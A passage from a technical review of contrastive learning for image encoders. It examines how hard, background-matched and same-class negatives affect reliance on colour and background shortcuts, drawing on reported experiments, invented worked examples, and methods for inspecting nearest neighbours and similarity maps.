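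Ge and colleagues also tested an encoder trained with MoCHi, which makes hard negatives without regard to what they share with the anchor. The encoder matched MoCo-v2 on photographs but scored lower on sketches, at 16.3%. If this result holds up in repeated runs, the cue that a negative shares with the anchor matters as well as how hard the negative is.

The most direct test of the colour shortcut in photographs was to train without colour distortion. As expected, this lowered MoCo-v2's accuracy on ImageNet-100, from 77.9% with ordinary training to 70.4%. Adding patch negatives, still without colour distortion, raised it to 76.4%. The two runs without colour distortion generated anchors and positives in the same way, so the negatives must have caused the improvement.

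Patch negatives raised accuracy by 6.0 points without colour distortion but by only 1.5 points with it, so most of the larger gain probably came from blocking the use of colour. Some of it could have come from a weaker reliance on texture, which patch negatives also share with the anchor. The test measured only accuracy on object classes, not how much colour information remained in the embeddings.

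Adding a patch negative to BYOL left its accuracy on photographs at 78.8% and raised its accuracy on sketches from 35.8% to 36.8%. When the negative was a random photograph, accuracy on photographs fell to 57.2%. The small gain on sketches was therefore not a general effect of adding negatives to BYOL.

### Matched negatives in training with labels

CLAD, by Wang and colleagues, adds a contrastive loss to ordinary supervised training. It fine-tunes a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on the nine classes of ImageNet-9. The positive shows the anchor's object on a background from another class, such as a dog in the underwater scene from a fish image.

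CLAD reuses these edited pictures as negatives. It keeps nine queues of embeddings, one for each background class, and puts the dog in the underwater scene into the fish queue. When the anchor is a fish, its 32 negatives come from that queue, so each has a background typical of fish, though not the anchor's exact background. Every edited picture combines an object and a background with different class labels, so none of these negatives shows a fish, and CLAD needs no extra step to exclude same-class negatives.

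A variant called CLAD+ also trains the network to classify the edited positives. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of matching backgrounds by training versions of both methods in which the negatives had backgrounds from random classes.

| Training | Unaltered | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 96.0% | 87.5% | 73.4% | 14.1 |
| Labels only, on pictures with random backgrounds | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 0.4 |
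| CLAD, random negatives | 95.5% | 88.9% | 85.3% | 3.6 |
| CLAD, matched negatives | 95.9% | 90.1% | 87.5% | 2.6 |
| CLAD+, random negatives | 95.4% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 1.2 |
| CLAD+, matched negatives | 95.6% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 1.2 |

Both methods made the network much less dependent on background. They also avoided the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures that training only on random backgrounds caused. But most of the gain did not depend on matching the negatives' backgrounds to the anchor's. CLAD improved accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 14.1 points, and 11.9 of those remained when the negatives had random backgrounds. In CLAD+, matching added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

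The 2.2 points that matching added to CLAD may not be due to background alone. Negatives with random backgrounds can show objects of the anchor's own class, but the matched queues exclude such images, so avoiding same-class negatives may explain part of the gain.

Wang and colleagues also built a version of CLAD for texture, in which positives keep the anchor's shape but get a new texture, and negatives share the anchor's texture. This version raised accuracy on sketches from 40.1% to 61.0%, while the background version left it almost unchanged at 39.7%. The texture version reduced the background gap only from 14.1 to 10.4 points. Removing one shortcut did little to remove the other, as expected if training mainly discourages the cue it makes unreliable.

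### Poor masks and visible edits

Replacing an image's background depends on a mask that separates the background from the object. If the mask misses part of a bird, the matched negative will still contain that part, and training will push the encoder away from a feature that helps identify the class. Ryali and colleagues measured the harm from mask errors by deliberately distorting the masks.

| Mask | Grey backgrounds | BG_Swaps |
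|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Rotated by up to 25 degrees | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| Shifted by up to 25% of the object's size | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Rectangle around the object | 67.8% | 68.7% |

Every score is still above ordinary MoCo-v2's 67.7%, and BG_Swaps kept half its gain even when the mask was only a rectangle. But these figures measure accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and poor masks might worsen the background gap more.

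The undistorted masks in this test came from a network trained on 10,553 pictures in which people had outlined the objects. Masks from a network trained without human labels gave nearly the same accuracy for BG_Swaps, 69.5%. The choice of masks also affected CLAD only slightly. CLAD normally uses a segmentation program that needs a box around each object. Switching to an automatic network lowered its accuracy on Mixed-Rand from 87.5% to 87.1%, and that of CLAD+ from 89.3% to 88.3%.

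Editing can also introduce a shortcut. If only negatives have pasted edges, an encoder can push them away by detecting the edges, without learning anything about objects. In BG_Swaps, some anchors and positives have pasted edges too, and the method worked best when edits were about equally common in positives and negatives. CLAD avoids the problem almost completely because all its stored negatives were once positives and have the same kind of edges.

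The patch negatives are more exposed to it, because their grid lines never appear in an anchor or positive. Ge and colleagues point out that a single network layer could detect these lines, and they vary the patch size to make this harder. Their encoders did not seem to rely on the lines. Training with patch negatives also reduced the average similarity between photographs and texture negatives, from 0.41 to 0.35 at α = 2 and to 0.19 at α = 3. Texture negatives have no grid lines and were not used in that training, so the encoder must have learned something about the pictures' content.

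### When the task needs the shared cue

Matched negatives discourage the use of a cue whether or not a later task needs it. Ryali and colleagues tested this on Places-205, a scene recognition task in which the background often identifies the scene. A linear readout of MoCo-v2's embeddings scored 28.7%, against 27.3% with grey backgrounds and 25.8% with BG_Swaps, the method that had most reduced dependence on background in ImageNet-9. BYOL, which uses no negatives, also fell from 44.5% to 42.1% with new backgrounds, so negatives alone do not explain the drop in accuracy.

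Patch negatives similarly reduce accuracy on fine distinctions between classes. When Ge and colleagues raised α to 3, accuracy at identifying dog breeds fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy at recognising that a picture showed a dog barely changed, from 97.8% to 97.7%. Coat colour and texture help to distinguish breeds, and the patches contain both. Large patches can also contain an entire ear or eye, so a strong push away from these patches may reduce the model's use of those parts too.

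Some collections already contain pictures that share a background or colour. A fixed wildlife camera takes many photographs of the same clearing, pictures from one microscope slide share its stain, and frames of a video often share a setting. Drawing an anchor's negatives from the same camera, slide or video would make those shared cues less useful for finding the positive, without masks or pasted edges. But pictures from one source often show the same kind of object too, and neighbouring frames may show the same individual bird. The encoder would then have to separate two pictures of that bird by other differences, such as the light or the position of a branch.

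## Negatives that share the anchor's class

Suppose the anchor is a yellow bird and one of its negatives is a crow. The positive and the negative both show birds, so the encoder has to tell them apart by something other than class, such as the yellow plumage, the leaves in the background or the angle of the bird's head. A negative of the anchor's class therefore rewards the encoder for using colour, background and individual detail instead of class. If hard-negative sampling selects many such negatives, it could strengthen the colour shortcut that it weakened on Trifeature.

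Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*, use two photographs of dogs to illustrate the problem with negatives from the anchor's class. Treating one photograph as a negative for the other encourages the model to discard the shared features that identify both animals as dogs. Huynh and colleagues also expect such pairs to slow training, because the loss pulls a view of a dog's head towards a view of the same dog's fur while pushing it away from similar fur on another dog.

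### How a shared class shifts an encoder towards colour

In a simple model of the mechanism, the encoder's vectors have a class part and a colour part, and a number *a* between 0 and 1 measures how much the encoder relies on class. Two pictures have similarity *a* if they share only their class, 1 − *a* if they share only their colour, 1 if they share both and 0 if they share neither.

1. If augmentation leaves its colour intact, the positive shares both class and colour with the anchor, so its similarity is 1 whatever the value of a.
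2. A crow shares only the yellow bird's class. Training can lower its similarity by reducing a, which makes the encoder rely more on colour.
3. A yellow taxi shares only the bird's colour. Training can lower its similarity by raising a.
4. Another yellow bird has a similarity of 1 and a grey lorry has a similarity of 0. Changing a affects neither.

Whether the encoder moves towards class or colour therefore depends on whether the taxi or the crow negatives affect it more. If every negative shared the anchor's class, as the crows do, then by Proposition 2 every encoder that minimised the limiting loss would suppress class.

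An anomaly detector often learns from normal examples of a single kind, so all its negatives share the anchor's class. *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that training then spreads the normal examples apart, although the detector needs them to form a compact cluster.

### An example with ten classes and ten colours

Invented figures show how hard-negative sampling can change the balance. Suppose a collection has ten equally common classes and ten equally common colours, and class and colour are independent. The encoder represents only one of these features, and gives two pictures a similarity of 0.8 if they match on it and 0 if they don't. The sampling rule uses β = 5 and τ = 1 (β = 2.5 and τ = 0.5 would give the same result).

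A match multiplies a picture's selection weight by e^(5 × 0.8), or about 54.6. One picture in ten matches, so the matching pictures have a total weight of 0.1 × 54.6 = 5.46, and the others 0.9. The matching pictures therefore make up 5.46/6.36, or 86%, of the sampled negatives.

| Negative for a yellow bird | Random sampling | Encoder represents only colour | Encoder represents only class |
|---|---|---|---|
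| Same class and colour (another yellow bird) | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Same class only (crow) | 9% | 1% | 77% |
| Same colour only (yellow taxi) | 9% | 77% | 1% |
| Neither (grey lorry) | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Total sharing the anchor's colour | 10% | 86% | 10% |
| Total sharing the anchor's class | 10% | 10% | 86% |

With the colour encoder, negatives like the taxi are about 55 times as common as negatives like the crow, so training favours class. With the class encoder, the ratio is reversed and training favours colour. The feature that training favours can therefore change as the encoder learns. If the encoder gave each shared feature a similarity of 0.4, crows and taxis would each make up 25% of the sample and their effects would cancel. In this example, hard negatives strengthen the colour shortcut only once the encoder relies more on class than on colour.

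Class and colour are rarely independent in photographs. Suppose that half the pictures in the anchor's class share its colour, while each colour still covers a tenth of the collection. Then 44% of the colour encoder's sampled negatives share the anchor's class, and almost all of these also share its colour. Neither class nor colour can separate the negatives that share both from the anchor, so the encoder has to use something else, such as the pose or the background.

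### The number of classes and the temperature

The same model shows when same-class negatives matter under random sampling. Let p_class be the share of negatives that match the anchor only in class, and p_colour the share that match it only in colour. Under the loss's exponential weighting, the two groups push with strengths proportional to p_class·exp(a/τ) and p_colour·exp((1 − a)/τ). These are equal when

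$$a = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tau \log\frac{p_{\text{colour}}}{p_{\text{class}}}\right)$$

If this exceeds 1, the best value of a is 1. The table assumes ten colours.

| Number of classes | a at τ = 0.5 | a at τ = 0.2 | a at τ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.66 |

Without same-class negatives, a would be 1 in every cell. The model therefore predicts that removing them will help most when there are few classes or the temperature is low. The model's exact values mean little, because colour distortion makes colour less reliable and a real encoder can represent images in many more ways, such as by giving every combination of class and colour its own direction.

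Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, prove a related result for any encoder. They compare an ordinary contrastive loss with one that leaves out same-class negatives. (Both omit the positive from the denominator.) With C equally common classes, the difference between the two losses is at most

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

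Luthra and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the contrastive loss changes when negatives from the anchor's class are removed. For classes of equal size, the bound is 0.60 with ten classes and 0.007 with 1,000. They also prove that the loss without same-class negatives is lowest when each class collapses to a single point and the points are as far apart as possible. They take the two results together to explain why encoders trained without labels often group pictures by class.

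However, their formula has no temperature. Adding one replaces e² with e^(2/τ), which raises the bound for 1,000 classes from 0.007 to 3.1 at τ = 0.2. The guarantee is therefore weak at the temperatures MoCo uses. It also assumes that every picture has equal weight as a negative, so it does not cover hard-negative sampling.

The bound depends only on the sizes of the classes, so it would be the same if the labels described 1,000 equally common backgrounds instead of 1,000 kinds of object. The theorem therefore does not explain why an encoder would group pictures by object rather than by background.

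Other theoretical papers disagree about how much harm same-class negatives must do. *Investigating the Role of Negatives in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off in which a larger set of negatives helps by covering more classes but also includes more pictures from the anchor's class. *Do More Negative Samples Necessarily Hurt in Contrastive Learning?* (2022) proves that the harm is not inevitable. In its simplified model, where classes do not overlap, the best encoder gives all pictures in a class the same vector and different classes different vectors, even though some negatives share the anchor's class.

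But the positive in that model is another random picture from the anchor's class. A crow could be the positive for a yellow bird, so the loss itself pulls the representations of images in that class together. SimCLR's loss doesn't have this effect, because its positive always comes from the anchor's own photograph.

### Removing negatives with the help of labels

Cai and colleagues measured how much same-class negatives reduce accuracy on ImageNet. They trained MoCo-v2 for 200 epochs, using labels only to decide which negatives to remove at each step. They replaced the removed negatives with slightly older ones, so the total number stayed the same. The table gives the accuracy of a linear readout, averaged over three runs.

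| Negatives removed | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.78% | 67.48% |
| Hardest 0.1% | 66.25% | 67.64% |
| All same-class negatives | 66.61% | 68.07% |
| Same-class negatives in the hardest 0.1% | 66.43% | 67.67% |
| Different-class negatives in the hardest 0.1% | 63.69% | 67.38% |
| Same-class negatives outside the hardest 0.1% | 65.06% | 67.79% |

In a queue of 65,536 negatives, the hardest 0.1% is only about 66. At τ = 0.07, removing all of these raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Removing only those in the anchor's class raised it by slightly more, and removing only those from other classes lowered it by 1.1 points. The hardest negatives were therefore harmful because many shared the anchor's class, but the others were useful.

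Most of the harm at this temperature came from very hard same-class negatives. Removing the easier same-class negatives added only 0.3 points, which is consistent with the small weight the loss gives to easy negatives.

At τ = 0.2, MoCo-v2's default, removing all same-class negatives raised accuracy by 0.6 points, a third of the gain at 0.07. The other differences at this temperature are at most about 0.3 points, and several are close to the variation between runs. Same-class negatives do not fully explain why the lower temperature did worse, because even without them, accuracy at 0.07 was below that of ordinary training at 0.2.

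These results do not mean that hard negatives are harmful in general. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained encoders on one subset of the negatives at a time.

| Negatives used | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hardest 5% | 66.7% |
| Next 5% | 51.9% |
| The 5% after that | 19.5% |
| All except the hardest 5% | 62.1% |

Training with only the hardest 5% of negatives came within a point of ordinary training, even though same-class negatives are over-represented among them. Training with all of the other 95% did clearly worse. Skipping every hard negative to avoid same-class ones would therefore discard the most useful part of the queue.

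Whether a negative shares the anchor's class also depends on the task. ImageNet has separate classes for many breeds of dog, so a terrier is a useful hard negative for a hound when the task is to name the breed. If the task were only to recognise dogs, the terrier would be a same-class negative, and removing it might help.

### Accuracy and the use of colour

Cai and colleagues suggest that pushing apart pictures with the same content "would force the network to emphasize, rather than ignore, these superficial dissimilarities". In their experiments, removing same-class negatives improved accuracy, which supports part of this explanation. But they measured only accuracy on object classes, so it is an inference that the network relied more on colour or background.

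Same-class negatives could lower accuracy without making the encoder rely more on colour. Pushing images of birds apart might scatter their representations over the sphere, making them harder for a linear classifier to separate from other classes, without changing how much colour information they contain. The conflicting pushes that Huynh and colleagues describe might also slow the learning of every feature. To separate these explanations, researchers could train encoders with and without same-class negatives, then compare their background gaps on ImageNet-9 and how well a linear readout identifies colour from each.

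In Cai and colleagues' list of the most similar pairs of classes, monarch butterflies and daisies had an average similarity of 0.92 after training, and dogsleds and skis had 0.79. Butterflies often sit on flowers, and dogsleds and skis both appear in snow, so the encoder may be responding to these shared settings, though a photograph labelled "daisy" may also contain a butterfly.

Some closely related classes, by contrast, had very dissimilar representations. Two breeds of dog, the Ibizan hound and the keeshond, had an average similarity of −0.59, far below the 0 expected of unrelated pictures. The amplification argument predicts this if "dog" is the class of interest, but pushing the breeds apart could equally help the encoder distinguish them. Cai and colleagues had no explanation for it. The averages also rest on few pictures, because the researchers sampled only 2,000 anchors and 2,000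 negatives across ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Same-class negatives become harder during training

Kalantidis and colleagues used labels to follow same-class negatives through training. They trained MoCo-v2 on ImageNet-100 with a queue of 16,384 embeddings, of which about 164 would share a given anchor's class. For each anchor, they counted the same-class negatives among the 1,024 hardest. These would make up about 1% of the 1,024 if class had no influence on similarity, and 16% if every same-class negative in the queue were among them.

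The share of hard negatives that came from the anchor's class rose as training went on and the embeddings improved. It also rose in a run that removed same-class negatives from the loss, and in that run the pictures of each class moved closer together. As in the example with ten classes, more of the hard negatives come from the anchor's class as the encoder gets better at representing class. A method that selects hard negatives would therefore select same-class negatives more often late in training than at the start.

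Removing same-class negatives raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.8%, compared with 86.2% for a network trained with labels. This 3.8-point gain is much larger than the 0.6 points Cai and colleagues found at the same temperature on all of ImageNet. One likely reason is that ImageNet-100 has a tenth as many classes, so same-class negatives are ten times as common. The two experiments also used different numbers of images and different queues, which may explain part of the difference.

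Same-class negatives seem to reduce accuracy less when training is longer. With MoCHi's synthetic negatives, removing same-class negatives raised accuracy from 79.0% to 82.5% after 200 epochs, but only from 84.5% to 85.2% after 800. If these negatives kept pushing the encoder towards shortcuts, the loss of accuracy should have grown as they became more common among the hardest negatives during training. The result fits better with the idea that they slow training. However, the 800-epoch figures come from single runs, and they are so close to the accuracy of the network trained with labels that there was little room for a larger gain.

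Huynh and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for only 100 epochs and removed, for each anchor, the two negatives that a label-free method judged most likely to share its class. This changed accuracy by up to one point, although each anchor had 8,190 negatives and the method identified same-class negatives with only about 40% accuracy. The gain was larger with larger crops, possibly because large crops of two dogs are more likely to show the same parts.

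Kalantidis and colleagues found that about 8% of MoCHi's synthetic negatives were mixed using at least one picture of the anchor's class, so the method pushed some pictures of the same class apart. By the end of training, slightly fewer of the hardest negatives shared the anchor's class than in ordinary MoCo-v2, but accuracy was a point higher. Pictures of one class can evidently move apart while a linear classifier gets better at separating them from other classes, so a larger distance between two birds does not by itself mean that the encoder has lost the class feature.

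Stronger selection reduced accuracy much more. In early experiments, Kalantidis and colleagues drew negatives from the top of the ranking, with a probability that increased with their similarity to the anchor, and accuracy fell by 10 to 30%. They attribute the drop to the negatives being too hard, but they did not repeat the test without same-class negatives, so it is unclear whether those negatives were the cause.

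### Similar pictures from different classes

Hard negatives from other classes helped in Cai and colleagues' experiments, but a later study seems to find the opposite. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Difficult-to-Learn Examples in Contrastive Learning*, studied pictures near the boundary between two classes, such as one of a cat that looks like a dog. The final version of the paper, *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), reports that removing the influence of such pictures improves the embeddings.

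The researchers first created difficult images by blending some CIFAR-10 images with others. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 88.3% with no blended images to 87.7% with 20% blended images and 86.2% with 30%. Removing the blended images raised accuracy again, even though it left fewer training images.

For ordinary pictures, Zhang and colleagues looked for difficult pairs without using labels. They ranked all the pairs in a batch by similarity and assumed that the most similar, the top 15% on CIFAR-10, shared a class. They treated the next group, from 15% to 22%, as difficult pairs from different classes. By the end of training, nearly all the pairs in this group did come from different classes.

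One change to the loss set the similarity of each difficult pair to zero, so the loss no longer pushed the two pictures apart. A second change gave those pairs a lower temperature, so the loss pushed their pictures apart more strongly.

| Dataset | SimCLR | Difficult pairs removed | Lower temperature for difficult pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.26% | 89.03% | 89.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.95% | 60.31% | 61.67% |
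| STL-10 | 75.98% | 76.10% | 76.62% |
| TinyImagenet | 69.58% | 71.06% | 78.52% |
| ImageNet, at low resolution | 37.62% | 37.79% | 38.48% |

Removing the pairs helped a little, but giving them more weight helped more on every dataset. The table therefore does not show that pushing similar pictures of different classes apart is harmful. It is closer to Cai and colleagues' finding that such negatives are useful. (The nine-point gain on TinyImagenet is so far out of line with the others that it needs repeating.)

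Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They prove an upper bound on the readout's error, of the form

$$\text{error} \le \frac{4\delta}{1-\lambda} + 8\delta$$

Here δ is an upper limit on how often a suitable classifier would get the class wrong from an augmented view, and λ rises as pictures from different classes become more alike. A higher bound does not prove that the error is higher. When the share of blended images went from zero to 30%, the estimate of λ rose from 0.0000293 to 0.0000372, which raises the bound by only about three parts in a million if δ stays the same. The two-point drop in accuracy must therefore have another source. One possible source is a higher δ, because a blend of a cat and a dog has no clear class.

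On a 100-point scale, difficult pairs were on average 3.1 points more similar than other different-class pairs on ImageNet, compared with 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet has more pictures of different classes with similar backgrounds, but they did not test this. If they are right, many of their difficult pairs resemble the matched negatives in BG_Swaps, which would help explain why giving those pairs more weight improved accuracy.

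## What the most similar images show during training

Researchers can see which pictures an encoder places close together by choosing one picture, the anchor, and ranking others by their similarity to it. Classification accuracy does not measure this. They repeat the ranking with checkpoints, which are copies of the encoder saved at different points in training. The encoder probably relies on colour if the pictures nearest to a yellow bird are yellow whatever they show, and on something closer to class if they are birds of many colours against many backgrounds.

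Rankings of the most similar images need a baseline. If a collection has ten equally common classes, chance would put about one bird among the ten images ranked nearest to a bird. Shared colour needs a baseline too, because yellow may be common in the collection.

### The yellow birds

Jiang and colleagues trained an encoder on STL10 with hard negatives chosen by their optimal-transport method. They ranked the images in one batch by similarity to an anchor image. Before training, one of the ten nearest images shared the anchor's class, the number expected by chance, and after 400 epochs seven did.

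They also displayed the ten negatives that their method was most likely to select for an anchor, next to ten random ones. Judged by eye, the selected pictures had colours and backgrounds more like the anchor's. Seven of them showed animals, compared with four of the random ones, but this is weak evidence because six of STL10's ten classes are animals. Ten random pictures include six animals on average, and nearly 40% of such draws include at least seven.

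The researchers then counted same-class pictures along the whole ranking at several epochs. As training went on, more of them were close to the anchor, but more were also far from it. The number of same-class pictures in a batch is fixed, so fewer must have been in the middle.

Jiang and colleagues displayed the five nearest and five farthest birds for one bird anchor to see what separated the two groups. The anchor and the nearest birds all had some yellow plumage, while the farthest birds had very different colours. They concluded that the model seemed to have learned "some irrelevant characteristic such as color" and discarded higher-level features common to all birds. They saw this as a drawback of hard negatives, which make the encoder separate the anchor from nearby images that often share its class.

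### Did the encoder discard the class?

The display contains only birds, so it cannot show where the encoder puts other yellow objects. The table gives invented similarities to a yellow bird for two encoders, one that represents only colour and one that represents class and colour equally.

| Picture | Colour only | Class and colour |
|---|---|---|
| Another yellow bird | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Yellow taxi | 0.8 | 0.4 |
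| Crow | 0 | 0.4 |
| Grey lorry | 0 | 0 |

Both encoders rank yellow birds first and crows last among the birds. They differ only in where they rank the taxi and the lorry, which a display of only birds omits.

The highest rank that Jiang and colleagues report for the ten birds is 254, which suggests a batch of 256 pictures. About 25 of the other 255 would then be birds, and we can calculate where they would fall in a random order.

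| | Five nearest birds | Five farthest birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks after training | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 225, 228, 244, 253, 254 |
| Average ranks in a random order | 10, 20, 30, 39, 49 | 207, 217, 226, 236, 246 |

Five of the six nearest pictures were birds. An encoder that represented only colour would produce this result for about one anchor in 18,000 if colour were unrelated to class, and for about one in nine if half of the yellow pictures in the collection were birds. The encoder therefore probably represented either class or a feature that often occurs with it, such as a typical background.

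About one random ordering in six would put at least five birds as far down the ranking as the farthest birds here. Their positions suggest that the encoder failed to group them with the anchor, but not that training pushed them unusually far away. An encoder that represented class and colour as in the table would have ranked them above most other pictures, so the display is still evidence against a strong class feature for this anchor.

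Embeddings trained with this method must still have held a good deal of information about class, even if colour dominated the distances between pictures. The best linear readouts classified STL10 pictures with 82.8% to 87.5% accuracy, depending on the loss.

A network can also keep both kinds of information in its rankings. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, compared the nearest neighbours of pictures at different layers of trained networks. They scored pictures for colour warmth (the balance of red and blue), edge density and texture roughness, and formed groups of 100 with high, middle and low values of each. By chance, 15.2% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours would share at least one group with it.

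In the early layers of all four networks, more than 48% did. The share fell in the late layers of the two networks trained with labels, but stayed high in DINOv2, which is trained without them. DINOv2's late layers also grouped pictures that people had given similar names. For a photograph of a dog on grass, they returned other dogs, mostly on similar grass. A network can therefore represent the anchor's class well even when the anchor's neighbours share its colour or background.

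### The same pattern without hard-negative selection

Jiang and colleagues did not show the same rankings for an encoder trained with random negatives, so we cannot tell from their displays whether hard negatives caused the pattern. In the closest comparison, *How does Contrastive Learning Organize Images?* (2023), Zhang, Lu and Xuan trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary contrastive method that does not select hard negatives, and three more with labels.

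For each contrastive network, they looked for the most similar pair of pictures from different classes. In a ResNet-18, the pair was a bird and an aeroplane, both dark against a blue sky. They also looked for the least similar pair within a class, and found pictures that differed in hue, shape and viewpoint. The networks trained with labels did not make these mistakes. (The pairs came from the training set, so those networks had already learned from the pictures' labels, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair.)

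Zhang, Lu and Xuan also measured how many of each picture's nearest neighbours shared its class.

| Number of neighbours | ResNet-18, contrastive | ResNet-18, labels | Vision transformer, contrastive | Vision transformer, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.6% | 96.7% | 84.7% | 98.9% |
| 100 | 84.6% | 96.7% | 80.5% | 98.9% |
| 1,000 | 70.9% | 96.6% | 52.7% | 98.8% |

With contrastive training, most of a picture's nearest neighbours share its class, but the proportion falls as more neighbours are counted. The 1,000 nearest neighbours are about 2% of CIFAR-10, and the ten nearest pictures in a batch of 256 are about 4% of the batch. Seven same-class pictures among those ten is therefore close to what ordinary contrastive training gives on CIFAR-10, though the datasets differ.

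During training, the researchers also tracked a standard score that divides the spread between classes by the spread within them. In the contrastive networks, it hardly changed, even as a linear readout became more accurate. A second score, which gives most weight to nearby pictures, rose with accuracy. Each class seems to form many small groups of similar-looking pictures that never merge into one.

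This is much like what Jiang and colleagues saw, where some birds moved closer to the anchor and others stayed far away. Hard negatives may still make the pattern stronger. But random negatives also include same-class images, and even without those, nothing in the loss directly pulls two different birds together.

### From similar colours to similar content

Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues (2021), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, trained an encoder on ImageNet using each picture's nearest neighbour in a queue as its positive. Early in training, the neighbours mostly matched in colour and texture, and later they more often matched in class. By the end, the nearest neighbour shared the picture's class about 57% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

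Some matches late in training still depended on the setting. One group of neighbours consisted of underwater scenes, and another of pictures containing cages. Dwibedi and colleagues suggest that random crops explain some of the mismatches, because a crop can contain only background. Their result is only weak evidence about the effect of negatives, since the method pulls neighbours together where hard-negative training would push them apart.

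*Dark Side Augmentation* (Mohwald, Jenicek and Chum, 2023) is a closer comparison because its method selects hard negatives. The method trains a network to find photographs of the same landmark by day and by night. Night photographs are scarce, so before each epoch a second network turns a quarter of the anchors into artificial night scenes. The positive is a photograph of the same landmark, usually taken by day. The negatives are the five most similar photographs of other landmarks, chosen again at the start of every epoch.

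The paper shows these negatives for two anchors. At epoch 0, the negatives for a darkened anchor were mostly other dark photographs. By epoch 20, they resembled the anchor in content, and some were daytime photographs. In two further examples, a night photograph moved closer to a day photograph of the same landmark, relative to its distance from a night photograph of a different landmark.

These displays are as small as those of Jiang and colleagues, but a test on separate photographs supports them. In that test, which used real night photographs from Tokyo, adding artificial night scenes to the training data raised mean average precision (where 100 is perfect) from 70.9 to 77.1 for finding night views that match a day view, and from 76.1 to 80.3 for finding day views that match a night view. Both networks trained on hard negatives, so the gain came from the night scenes and the negatives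 chosen to match them.

The method differs from that of Jiang and colleagues in ways that could explain the opposite result:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Mohwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Trained on ImageNet with labels |
| Positive | Another view of the same photograph | Another photograph of the same landmark |
| Can negatives share the anchor's class or landmark? | Yes | No |
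| Unwanted cue | Colour, partly distorted in both views | Darkness, often present only in the anchor |

Pairing a dark anchor with a bright positive directly penalises the model for relying on darkness. Dark negatives of other landmarks do the same, much like the negatives with matched backgrounds in BG_Swaps. Because no negative shows the anchor's landmark, training never pushes apart two views of the same building. The results fit the idea that a hard negative's effect depends on what it shares with the anchor, but they cannot confirm it because several conditions changed together.

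Results from training with labels give some idea of when to save checkpoints. In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) trained six networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet for 400 epochs. They measured the similarity between classes by comparing the final layer's weights for each class.

The similarities between classes changed in three phases during training. Similar classes first moved closer together, and were closest after about 15 epochs in convolutional networks and 40 in transformers. The networks then separated those classes again, and finally the similarities levelled off. Agreement with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, grew most in about the first 25 epochs. After only five epochs, a ResNet-18 already had separate groups for animals and artificial objects.

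Filus and Żarski compared classes rather than individual pictures and did not test colour or background, so their study leaves open whether contrastive encoders go through the same phases. It does show that similarities can rise and then fall. Two displays, one before training and one after 400 epochs, would not reveal such a change.

### Locating the source of a similarity

A ranking shows which pictures are close, but not which parts of them are responsible. Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, introduced maps that divide a similarity score among the regions of a picture. A convolutional network ends with a grid of positions, each with its own list of numbers. Many networks average these lists to get the embedding. The cosine similarity of two pictures is then a sum over the grid:

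$$s = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p} a_p \cdot b$$

Here a_p is the list at position p in one picture, b is the averaged list for the other picture, and Z is a constant that scales the total. Each term is one position's contribution to the similarity. If two photographs of yellow birds have a similarity of 0.80, and the positions covering the leaves contribute 0.65, the background accounts for about four fifths of the similarity.

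Stylianou and colleagues made such maps during training. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further using labels that identified photographs of the same landmark or hotel. For one landmark, the maps highlighted the skyline after 5,000 training steps and later narrowed to particular buildings. For a hotel room, the maps showed no clear focus at 5,000 steps but highlighted the headboard by 50,000.

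These maps are better suited to testing backgrounds than colours, because when a map highlights the bird, the cause may be its yellow plumage or the shape of its wing. The maps also show position only approximately, since each point in the final grid depends on a large part of the picture. The sum is exact for the encoder's averaged output but not for the vector in SimCLR's loss, which has first passed through the projection head.

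In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) followed a similar inspection with a test that traces a similarity score back to pairs of features, one from each picture. In ImageNet photographs of people with fish, SimCLR's similarity scores came mostly from the people. Barlow Twins, which trains without negatives, had the same weakness. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute it to cropping, because a person in the middle of a photograph usually appears in both cropped views and is enough to match them.

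They then trained linear classifiers to distinguish 16 kinds of fish. When they tested these only on photographs with people, with the classes balanced so that a person gave no clue to the kind of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. Photographs with people may also be harder for other reasons, but the accuracy of a network trained with labels was generally more stable. The test showed that relying on the cue suggested by the inspection lowered accuracy. Jiang and colleagues inspected images but did not run such a test.

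### An inspection that could decide the matter

To find out whether hard negatives make an encoder rely on colour, researchers would need to train encoders that differ only in their negatives. Four kinds of training run would separate the effect of a negative's hardness from the effect of its sharing a class with the anchor image.

| | Same-class negatives allowed | Same-class negatives removed with labels |
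|---|---|---|
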